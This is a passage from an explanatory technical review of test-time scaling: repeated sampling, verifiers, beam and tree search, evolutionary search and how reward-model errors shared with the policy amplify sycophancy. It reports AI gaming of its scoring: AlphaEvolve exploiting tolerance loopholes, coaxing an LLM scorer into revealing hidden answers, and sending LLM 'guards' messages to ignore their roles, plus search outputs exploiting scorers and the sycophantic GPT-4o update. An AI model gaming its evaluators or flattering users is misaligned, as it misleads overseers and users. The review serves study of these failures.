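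The best limit was sometimes higher. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose much more slowly with extra attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when costs were low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed.

### Why coverage runs ahead of selection

The same mixture of easy and hard questions affects coverage. Iyengar finds that majority voting levels off near 43% accuracy on Brown and colleagues' MATH samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though coverage reaches 98%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that the gap consists of problems the model can solve but the vote gets wrong.

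Coverage grows more slowly than the average solve rate suggests. The model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If it solved every problem at that rate, ten attempts would give a coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Iyengar measured 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts on easy problems add almost nothing after the first few, so they cannot make up for the hard ones.

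Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the general rule. On a single problem, the failure rate (1 − p)^N falls exponentially, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average failure rate is

∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

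Ten times as many attempts then remove about 90% of the remaining failures, whereas exponential decay would remove nearly all of them. More generally, if the density of solve rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to N^(−b). With b = 0.3, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this pattern for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but only as a power of N when averaged across problems.

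The late gains in coverage therefore come from the hardest questions, where an imperfect checker has its lowest ceiling. Suppose the policy solves half the questions in a set 53% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for an average of 27%. With the checker from the running example, the ceilings are 95% and 15%, which average 55%, while coverage approaches 100%. Putting the average solve rate into the formula would wrongly give a ceiling of 87%.

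### Right answers from faulty reasoning

These coverage figures depend on an answer key, which is also a checker. If the goal is a sound solution, a matching final answer is only a proxy.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check line by line the solutions that Llama and Qwen models gave to problems from MATH, the AIME competition and an olympiad-level set. Among solutions with correct final answers, the graders looked for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misread concepts, and ignored slips that didn't matter.

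In one case, a model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but both round down to 3, so the answer was right. In another, it found the maximum of an expression by assuming certain values without justifying them, and happened to get the correct answer, 17.

Accuracy generally rose with N under both kinds of grading, but the gap between them remained. This held for best-of-N, a vote weighted by reward-model scores, and two kinds of step-level search. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of the correct answers on harder problems, and were more common with general-purpose models than with ones specialised in mathematics.

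Coverage suffered more than best-of-N, which makes sense because coverage counts any lucky answer in the pool. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Best-of-N counts a lucky solution only if the reward model picks it.

The study used small sets of problems and did not test models that reason at length before answering. Some of the flaws were omissions, which matter less to a user who only needs the number. Brown and colleagues found mostly valid reasoning behind correct answers on easier, grade-school problems, which is consistent with flaws becoming more common as problems get harder.

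### Exact checkers

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, f is 0 and the ceiling is 100% for any question the policy can solve at all. The formula becomes

P(success) = 1 − (1 − τp)^N.

Rejecting correct answers now only causes delay. If the checker also accepts every correct answer, the success rate equals coverage, and finding a correct answer takes 1/p samples on average. For the hard question with p = 1%, that is 100 samples. The success rate approaches 100% as more samples are drawn, whereas with the imperfect checker it could never exceed 15%.

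*Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that testing an answer at a limited number of points can refute it by finding a counterexample but cannot prove it correct, because a fault may lie between the points. In a run of 20 mathematics problems, the check wrongly passed three answers, each because the sampled points missed the fault. Testing more points makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out.

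Formal proof comes much closer. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step of a proof. Brown and colleagues sampled Lean proofs for 130 competition problems and could return any proof that Lean accepted, so every increase in coverage also raised the success rate. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of these problems than GPT-4o did in one attempt.

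Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question. Wang and colleagues describe translating ordinary mathematics into formal language as a major difficulty. If a translation drops a condition, a policy may prove an easier theorem, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Drawing more samples will not reveal the error, because it is in the statement.

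An exact checker also cannot help if the policy never produces a correct answer. On CodeContests, none of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

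## Step-by-step search that prunes unfinished answers

Step-level search scores unfinished answers, so it can drop a bad start early and use the computation on better ones. But if it drops every start that leads to the right answer, later scoring can't recover that answer.

### A small worked tree

Suppose the policy in the running example solves the problem in two steps. It first factors or expands an equation, then writes the final answer.

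| First step | Chance | Answers that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | 40% | A (correct) 75% of the time, otherwise C or D |
| Expand | 60% | B 75% of the time, otherwise E, F or G |

The overall chances are the same as before: 30% for A and 45% for B.

In a small beam search, the policy writes four first steps, the procedure keeps the two with the highest scores, and the policy writes two endings for each. If the scorer scores factoring higher, the four finished solutions include A 85% of the time. Four independent solutions, which also take eight steps to write, include it 76% of the time.

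If the scorer gives expanding a higher score, A survives only when fewer than two of the four first steps expand the equation, and coverage drops to 17%. A larger search makes this worse. If the search samples 16 first steps, keeps four and completes each of them four times, coverage is about 0.1%, while 16 independent solutions include A 99.7% of the time. Best-of-N would keep all 16 until the end, so wrong scores for first steps would do no harm if the scorer rated A correctly once it was finished.

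Lookahead is meant to avoid such mistakes by delaying the score. In the version that Snell and colleagues tested, the policy generates up to k further steps with randomness switched off, and the scorer grades the result instead of the step. In the example, one step of lookahead turns "expand" into a solution that ends in B, which helps if the scorer can detect that B is wrong. Lookahead also requires about k + 1 times as much computation.

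Monte Carlo tree search builds the tree one branch at a time. It follows branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, adds a step, and has the policy finish the solution. It then uses the solution's score to update the average score of every step on the path. The search visits branches with poor averages less often, but it can return to them.

### Correct steps and promising steps

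A step's score can mean that the step is correct or that the solution will probably end in the right answer. Factoring and expanding are both valid algebra, so a perfect measure of correctness would score them equally, even though only factoring leads this policy to A. A perfect predictor of success would give factoring 75% and expanding 0%, but it might also give a high score to a faulty step that often leads to the right number by luck.

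Researchers usually call a model that scores whether each step is correct a process reward model, and one that predicts eventual success a value model, but the training data can blur the difference. Because human judgements of single steps are expensive, Snell and colleagues had the policy complete each partial solution several times and used the results to estimate whether the steps were correct. A model trained this way predicts how often that policy will succeed, so it can give a correct step a low score because the policy seldom reaches a correct answer from there.

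### An early lead that becomes a deficit

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling as the number of solutions each produced increased. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on the training problems of GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). From each model they trained two scorers, one to predict eventual success and the other to predict whether each step was correct. The step scorer was trained on labels from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset.

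At each step, the search generated eight times as many candidates as it kept. The researchers measured coverage and averaged three runs.

On GSM8K, with the step-correctness scorer, search led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution. Search had fallen behind by the time each produced 16, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, with the eventual-success scorer, repeated sampling overtook search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

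The table gives the difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. For the last two rows, the researchers left the tested level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Success scorer, 1 solution | Success scorer, 32 solutions | Step scorer, 1 solution | Step scorer, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
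| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions are mostly larger on harder and unfamiliar problems. Part of the difference between difficulty levels may come from the measure, since both methods probably solve almost all the easy problems, so the gap there cannot be large. The step scorer did worse than the success scorer, and the researchers thought this might be because the Math-Shepherd labels were noisy and sometimes missing.

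Search wrote eight candidates for every step it kept, so for the same number of finished solutions it generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling. Some of its early lead therefore came from extra computation, and it later fell behind despite still using more.

### Where the searches failed

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the success scorer and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial solution valid if the policy reached the right answer from it in at least one of 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. If the policy wrote no valid candidate at some step, they attributed the failure to generation. If it wrote valid candidates but the search kept none of them, they attributed the failure to selection. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems.

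Better selection would not necessarily have solved that many of the problems. A partial solution counts as valid if even one of its 16 completions reaches the right answer, perhaps by luck, and the search could still have failed after keeping it.

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence against the scorer. They replaced strict selection with a random draw that weighted each candidate by e^(score/T). The scorer learned from labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should lie roughly in that range, and with T = 10 the best candidate is only about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. This nearly random draw kept at least one valid candidate more often than taking the scorer's top eight did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both unfamiliar levels. The top eight may have been so alike that one misjudgement removed every valid path at once.

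When the researchers increased the number of candidate first steps up to 256, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the scorer's success at keeping a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell.

### Coverage and the final choice

Repeated sampling's lead in coverage matters only if a later step can recognise the right answer. An exact checker could turn the whole lead into solved problems. With an ordinary reward model, much of the lead could be lost when choosing the final answer, as most of the gain in coverage was in the experiments by Brown and colleagues.

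Coverage also ignores one of the main benefits of pruning, a larger share of correct solutions. If search returns 32 solutions of which 20 are correct, and repeated sampling returns 32 of which one is correct, both count as solving the problem. But it would be much easier to pick a correct answer from the first set, whether by vote or with a reward model. Yu and colleagues did not test this final selection.

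Snell and colleagues compared beam search, lookahead and best-of-N in 2024, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems. They added up the scores of solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. Lookahead generally did worse than both at the same budget.

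The result depended on question difficulty, defined by how often the policy solved each question in 2,048 attempts. On the easiest two-fifths of questions, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two-fifths, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On the hardest fifth, neither made much progress.

They attribute this to how often the policy finds correct solutions without guidance. On easy questions it already produces many, so further search mainly amplifies errors in the scorer. On harder questions, best-of-N may have no correct solution to choose from, and guidance at each step can help produce one. Some solutions found by search clearly exploited the scorer, either ending in repetitive steps that added nothing or consisting of only one or two steps.

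With one solution per problem, where coverage is the same as accuracy, Yu and colleagues also found that search helped most at the middle difficulty levels. The larger losses they report on hard problems are in coverage at 32 solutions, so they don't seem to conflict with this result.

Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to problem difficulty, for example using 16 solutions instead of 64. They did not count the computation needed to estimate difficulty, which in their experiment took far more samples than the search.

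### Newer scorers and models

A better scorer should prune fewer good paths. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the step scorer its developers trained for it. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither difference from best-of-8 was statistically significant, but both searches generated considerably more text than best-of-8.

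Greedy best-first search did far worse, at 46.0%. It always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree and stops as soon as one is complete, so it depends heavily on comparisons between solutions at different stages.

The policy produced at least one correct solution in eight attempts 79.8% of the time, so a better scorer could have helped. Cinquin and colleagues found that scores were less informative early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also weaker on kinds of problems that the scorer had not seen in training. Some of the weakness at early steps is unavoidable, because the same start can lead to a right or wrong answer, and even a perfect scorer could not predict which.

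Scorer quality had a much clearer effect in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, which used 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width k, the search kept k partial solutions and generated k continuations of each. One scorer measured the policy's confidence by the probability it assigned to the text, and the other was a step scorer trained on Math-Shepherd.

| Policy | Confidence, k = 1 | Confidence, k = 4 | Step scorer, k = 1 | Step scorer, k = 4 |
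|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

In one biology question, the search dropped a correct path with a confidence score of −3.050 in favor of a wrong one with a score of −3.041. The top two candidates' confidence scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections on that subject. The step scorer did improve results, but this took a lot of compute, since the widest search generated 16 candidates at every step. The study did not compare the search with best-of-N at equal compute.

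The paper also proposes a limit on how many candidates a search should consider. It assumes that one of n candidates is correct, that the correct one has a true quality Δ higher than the rest, and that the scorer adds independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then overtakes the correct one, on average, beyond roughly

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

With Δ = σ, this limit is less than three. But as with best-of-N, equal normal errors cannot make selection worse than a random pick. With 16 candidates, the scorer chooses the correct one about 26% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The losses with the confidence score therefore need a different explanation, such as a tendency to rate fluent but wrong steps too highly.

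Wider search does not always help stronger models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as the beam widened, accuracy levelled off or fell even for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, which reason at length before answering. Accuracy fell steadily for models without such reasoning.

A search can also prune without a reward model. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a search that prunes by the policy's probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and uses a reward model only on complete answers. The paper proves that this can have an advantage over best-of-N. Errors in the reward model then cannot remove a partial solution, though the search can still prune one that has low probability under the policy. In the running example, it would tend to keep the solutions that begin by expanding, because the policy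 gives them higher probability.

### How small errors add up

A scorer that is only slightly wrong at each step can still distort a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the policy writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely, and the goal is a string with no *c*. A perfect scorer would reject *c* and treat *a* and *b* equally. Suppose the actual scorer rates strings ending in *a* 10% too high, and the procedure picks each letter in proportion to its score. It then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

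Over 10,000 letters, this gives about 5,238 a's, while an unbiased procedure would average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The two procedures therefore produce almost entirely different strings. Every string still satisfies the rule, so the bias reduces the variety of outputs but not their correctness. A preference that looks harmless at each step would matter more if it also made wrong answers more likely.

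Rohatgi and colleagues address imperfect scores for partial answers by letting the search sometimes erase its latest step. A score that arrives one step late, for example, can't help choose the current step but can still show that the previous one was a mistake. If the scores of finished answers are exact, a suitable rule for moving forward and back eventually produces each answer with the right probability, even when the scores of partial answers are imperfect. Ordinary beam search has no such guarantee, and they show that it can fail even when the scores of partial answers are exact.

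### Search in image generation

Search can also improve images, but it risks overfitting to one idea of a good image. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) used a model with 2 billion parameters that builds an image in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. At each stage, beam search completed every candidate image before scoring it, as in lookahead, and then kept the best partial versions. Because it reused the early stages, the search used less compute than drawing the same number of independent images.

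One study compared beam search with best-of-N, which it calls random search, on 200 prompts with 390 images per prompt. One scorer measured visual appeal, and another how well the image matched the prompt.

| Method | Scorer used | Visual appeal | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | None | 6.06 | 0.71 |
| Best-of-N | Visual appeal | 7.19 | 0.67 |
| Beam search | Visual appeal | 7.75 | 0.67 |
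| Best-of-N | Match to prompt | 5.83 | 0.80 |
| Beam search | Match to prompt | 5.86 | 0.86 |

Selecting for either quality reduced the other. But beam search raised the chosen score more than best-of-N did, without lowering the other any further, and used 46% less computation. Selecting with a third scorer, trained on human preferences, lowered neither score. All of these scores are automatic, so they don't show whether people would have preferred the images. On a separate test of object counts, colours and positions, beam search raised the overall score from 0.67 to 0.83.

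### Evolutionary search and faulty scoring programs

Evolutionary search grades complete candidates and feeds the best ones back to the policy. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, a scoring program runs and grades the new versions, and the next round builds on those with high scores. Best-of-N can exploit a flaw in the score only if the policy happens to write an answer that benefits from it, whereas evolutionary search can start from a candidate that benefits slightly and increase that benefit over many rounds.

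*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. But the researchers also saw what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring.

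One problem asks whether a polygon can exist in which every corner has at least four other corners at the same distance from it. The first scoring program counted distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the researchers, describes in *math discovery at scale* how AlphaEvolve then placed many of the corners almost on top of each other, so that their distances fell within the tolerance. The researchers changed the score to divide the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which heavily penalized crowded corners. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

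The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the shape only at certain moments could accept a sofa that passes through the wall between checks. The score therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa in two dimensions. In a three-dimensional version, it found one with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

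*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reproduced that result and examined the scoring program. Strict settings certified a volume of 1.8179 for AlphaEvolve's path through the corridor, while looser ones certified only 1.7701. A cautious score should fall like this when the check is rougher. The program still had a bug that made it divide zero by zero for any movement without rotation, which reduced the certified volume to zero. This could give a good sofa too low a score, but it could not cause the program to certify an impossible one.

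Making a score more cautious can make it harder to search. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between them. It worked better than they expected a simple count of contacts to work, because distances reward near misses. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise warns that without a smoothly shaped score, the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes. But rewarding near misses can also create a loophole, as it did with the crowded polygons. One solution is to search with a smooth score and then check the winner exactly.

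A score can also be accurate but based on too narrow a set of tests. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a program that worked on grids of every size but tested it only on perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all the tested sizes, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes how pictures of the results helped its researchers notice when an apparently perfect score came from weak tests or a fault in the scoring.

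Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users to test winning programs on data not used in the search and to hide the scoring code from the language model. It also recommends running each program twice on the same input and suspecting any that finishes within microseconds, since it may already contain the answer.

Scoring is especially easy to exploit when it depends partly on a language model. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. Some phrasings led the model to reveal the function in its reply, and the best programs came to use these phrasings. The researchers then restricted the replies to "yes" or "no". This stopped the model from revealing the function, but it often answered difficult questions incorrectly.

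In another experiment, the scoring penalized a correct solution. AlphaEvolve had to find a $110 prize behind one of three doors by asking two questions of guards, some of whom lied. Within minutes it found a strategy that would always work with guards who followed the rules. But the guards were played by cheap language models that misunderstood its convoluted questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried messages that told the guards to ignore their roles and answer truthfully, and one of these earned the full $110 every time. That message solved the simulation but would be useless against guards who followed the puzzle's rules.

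## When the model and its scorer share the same error

A policy and its scorer often have a common origin. Developers commonly train a language model against a reward model before releasing it, and they may then use the same reward model, or another one trained on similar data, to choose among the model's answers. The argument against relying on selection in this case runs as follows:

1. The reward model overrates some kind of wrong answer.
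2. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy gives that wrong answer more often, perhaps more often than the right one.
3. A majority vote converges to the policy's most common answer, so it returns the trained-in fault.
4. Best-of-N with the same reward model returns the highest-scoring answer, so it returns the fault more often still.

If the argument is right, selection can correct the fault only with a scorer that rates the faulty answer below the right one.

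*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states the second premise as an exact formula. With the usual KL penalty, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

Suppose that before training, the policy in the running example gave the correct answer A 40% of the time, the wrong answer B 20%, and each of the other five wrong answers 8%. The reward model scores B 1.10 points above A, and A 0.18 points above the rest. With β = 1, ideal training then produces the running example's policy, which gives A 30% of the time, B 45%, and the others 5% each. A large vote would have returned A before training but returns B afterwards. With ten samples from the trained policy, best-of-ten using the same reward model does far worse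 here than voting. It returns B 99.7% of the time and A only 0.25%, while a vote returns A about 28% of the time.

The fourth premise depends on where the faulty answers rank. Let g be 1 for an answer with the fault and 0 for any other, and let u be the answer's score rank between 0 and 1. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N changes the rate of the fault by

N × Cov(g, u^(N−1)).

This is positive when faulty answers have a higher average u^(N−1) than the other answers. With two samples, that means a higher average rank. With a hundred samples, a few faulty answers with extremely high scores can be enough.

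### A checker with the policy's favourite mistake

Suppose the scorer is a checker that accepts A and B 90% of the time each, and the other wrong answers 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 270 that answer A, 405 that answer B and 12 or 13 others. Only 39% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 88.5% for the earlier checker, which accepted every wrong answer, including B, just 5% of the time. The new checker still improves on the policy's 30%, because it removes nearly all the other wrong answers. But because it accepts A and B at the same rate, their ratio stays at 2 to 3, as the policy learned it in training.

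An ordinary accuracy test could miss this. If the test set contained each of the six wrong answers once, the checker would accept 19% of them on average. A cruder checker that accepts A 60% of the time and every wrong answer 20% of the time looks worse on both counts, yet its ceiling is 56%. The policy gives B so often that the checker's acceptance rate for B matters more than its rates for all the other wrong answers combined.

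### Sycophancy in preference data and reward models

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. It is a good test of the argument because researchers have looked for it in human preferences, reward models and policies.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair of answers by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

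More recent measurements also find a modest preference for agreement, though it varies a lot between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta graded answers in three human preference datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Part of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. On false claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

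A reward model may not favour agreement even if raters usually do. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the model can fit the raters' choices exactly, whether it favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten, but only a 1% chance in the tenth, where the correction is superb. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

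One test of how often real reward models favour agreement used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. Each question had 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one because the user suggested it. On multiple-choice versions of grade-school problems, the rate was 25% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen and 51% for one of the same size and series built on Llama. Both models are small, but developers often use scorers of about this size.

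### What selection does to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to the same kind of questions. Larger N led to more sycophantic answers where the reward model favoured agreement and fewer where it favoured correction. They had grouped the questions using answers from a different model, so this result does not simply follow from the grouping. It supports the fourth premise for the 30–40% of questions with a biased score, and shows that selection worked as intended on most of the rest.

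The mixture helps to explain an older result. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected among them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Selection made the model less likely to change an answer to fit the user's opinion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the same reward model reduced both kinds of sycophancy more when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. The reward model had the same knowledge in both cases, so part of its bias came from which answers the conversation led it to reward.

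They also tested a harder case by telling the policy to be sycophantic and drawing 4,096 answers to each question. On the misconceptions that Claude 2 found most plausible, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred truthful answers would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because those batches contained no truthful answer. So in about half the cases, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

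The second premise, that training on preferences puts the fault into the policy, is more doubtful. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were just after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

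This finding changes the explanation of where the error came from, but it may not change the outcome. Voting fails whenever the policy's most common answer is wrong, whatever the cause. Selection fails if the reward model has the same preference, which it could have acquired from human raters or from the language model it was built on. The finding does undermine the idea that a developer could avoid the problem just by sampling from a model without preference training.

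A policy can also become more sycophantic without any change to its weights. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question, as personalised assistants may do, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Every sample for that user starts from the same description, so voting cannot average out its influence.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

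OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a similar fault reached the public. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not isolate the effect of the new reward, so on this account the reward is a likely contributor but not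 the proven cause.

The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI measures trials with small groups of users partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is much the same signal it used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass. The users who tried the update liked it, and automated evaluations also looked good. The warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

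The episode concerned training, but best-of-N with a scorer that predicts thumbs-up ratings would carry the same risk. It would choose the answer most likely to please the user from samples generated by a model already trained on a similar signal.

### Asking more judges

One response to an unreliable judge is to use several. Iyengar examined this approach using public data in which eight language models judged answers to MATH-500 problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight models judged the answer correct.

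Iyengar's analysis gives each answer its own probability that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. A large panel then accepts the answer if that probability is above one half and rejects it if it is below. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The ceiling on accuracy depends on the ratio T_k/F_k, so k calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

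F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁.

A panel does harm when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose judges in the running example accept A on 90% of calls and the rare wrong answers on 5%. The ceiling then depends on B.

| Share of calls that accept B | Ceiling with one call | With nine calls | With unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 71% | 100% |
| 60% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
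| 90% | 39% | 40% | 40% |

A large enough panel removes B completely if most calls reject it, but accepts B every time if most calls accept it, in which case the ceiling is 30/(30 + 45), or 40%. In the last row, the panel raises the ceiling slightly because it eliminates the rare wrong answers, but it doesn't remove B.

Iyengar found both kinds of result in real data. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.052) and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.026). The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, although its average hardly changed. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on 86% of questions. With 64 candidate answers per question, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points. More judges can therefore be worth using, but a developer has to measure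 how often they accept the policy's own wrong answers to find out.

Combining scorers in a more elaborate way helped on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Iyengar also selected the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that merges the verdicts of many weak scorers. The selected answer was right on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when judges selected it. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judge call.

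### Votes across different models

Different models may make different mistakes, so a vote among them could succeed where repeated samples from one model fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested this on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

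The paper attributes the shortfall to the models' tendency to choose the same wrong option. But the vote also weighted the weakest models, which scored under 60%, equally with the strongest. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote beat a typical member by nearly 10 points. The 98.4% figure also overstates the group's ability, since with four options and 15 models, at least one will often guess correctly. A vote across models is thus a reasonable choice when the best model is unknown, but a poor substitute for that model.

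Models can also fail on the same questions without giving the same wrong answer, which limits coverage. Iyengar compared how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved each of 128 MATH problems, and found a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Dividing the samples between the two raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the questions the first still fails, whatever its average accuracy. The overlap was smaller among software-repair systems, but all 175 of them failed to fix the same 26 of 500 bugs.

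### The majority answer as a training reward

A vote normally chooses an answer without changing the policy. *TTRL* (2025) describes a method that also trains the policy on the result. It draws 64 answers to a question that has no answer key, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it, which makes the majority answer the proxy objective.

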